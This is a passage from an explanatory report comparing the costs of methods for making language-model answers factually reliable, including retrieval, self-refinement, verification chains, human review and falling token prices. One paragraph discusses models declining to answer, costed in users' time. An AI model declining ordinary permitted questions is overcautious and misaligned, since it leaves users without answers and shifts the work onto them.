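Any system that relies on its own documents has to build and maintain an index. Storage is cheap. OpenAI charges $0.10 per gigabyte per day after the first gigabyte, plus $2.50 per 1,000 searches, so 10 gigabytes and 1,000 searches a day would cost about $100 a month. Keeping the contents right takes more work, because someone has to remove overruled cases, replace old guidelines and record which convention each figure follows. External correction needs the same upkeep as RAG because it relies on the same kind of records. Self-refinement and steering don't need this upkeep.

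Revision can also remove correct content, a loss that token costs don't include. FactCorrector lost correct claims, and Chain-of-Verification dropped correct names from its lists.

When a model declines to answer, the user may have to look up the answer or ask an expert. If that takes five minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour, it costs $2.50 per question, far more than any method in the worked example. A method that makes the model decline another 10% of questions would then add $250 per 1,000 questions, while answering all 1,000 directly costs $6.40. Prevention by instruction uses the fewest tokens, but it can be among the most expensive methods when users' time is included.

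Human review costs even more. To validate their test data, Wang and colleagues had two doctoral students judge whether sentences expressed particular claims. Each student spent 10 hours on 500 sentence-claim pairs, or 72 seconds per pair, with no searching. At the same $30 an hour, reviewing one claim would cost 60 cents and reviewing all 20 claims in an answer $12, about 30 times the price of the automated check.

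Reviewing only the flagged claims is cheaper, but false alarms add to the cost. The checker in Masimov's cardiology study flagged just over two claims for every real error it found. At 60 cents per claim, human review would cost about $1.28 per real error found. A physician would charge more and probably take longer.

### What falling prices change

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarizes work by the research group Epoch AI. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at 66% a quarter, and slows to about 32% a quarter two years later. The estimate comes from tests of mathematics, science and games, so the cost of reliable fact-checking may fall at a different rate.

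If all token costs fell 13-fold and search fees stayed the same, the worked example would change as follows.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 answers now | After a 13-fold fall in token costs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | $6.40 | $0.49 |
| RAG | $24.40 | $11.11 |
| Self-refinement | $18.00 | $1.38 |
| Chain-of-Verification | $19.40 | $1.49 |
| Claim-by-claim checking | $389.80 | $214.60 |

Extra passes without evidence would become almost free, but they would still be useless where they remove no errors. Claim-by-claim checking would cost only 45% less, because most of the remaining bill would be search fees. Developers can already get much of this saving by using a smaller model. Running the 20 checks on Claude Haiku 5.5 would cut the cost to about $231, though a weaker checker may make more mistakes.

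Cheaper tokens would also favor gating where searches still cost money. With the short model check, the break-even share of flagged answers would rise from 62% to 93%, because nearly all of the saving would come from avoided searches. For a company with free search, the break-even share would stay at 38%, because every cost in the formula would fall by the same proportion.

Total spending may not fall with prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen even though a given level of performance had become cheaper, partly because developers used larger models. Developers of fact-checking systems could also spend the savings on more claims, more samples or longer reasoning. Users would still have to wait, since a lower price per token doesn't reduce the number of steps that must run in sequence. It also wouldn't reduce the hours people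 spend maintaining an index, reviewing flags and answering the questions a model declined.
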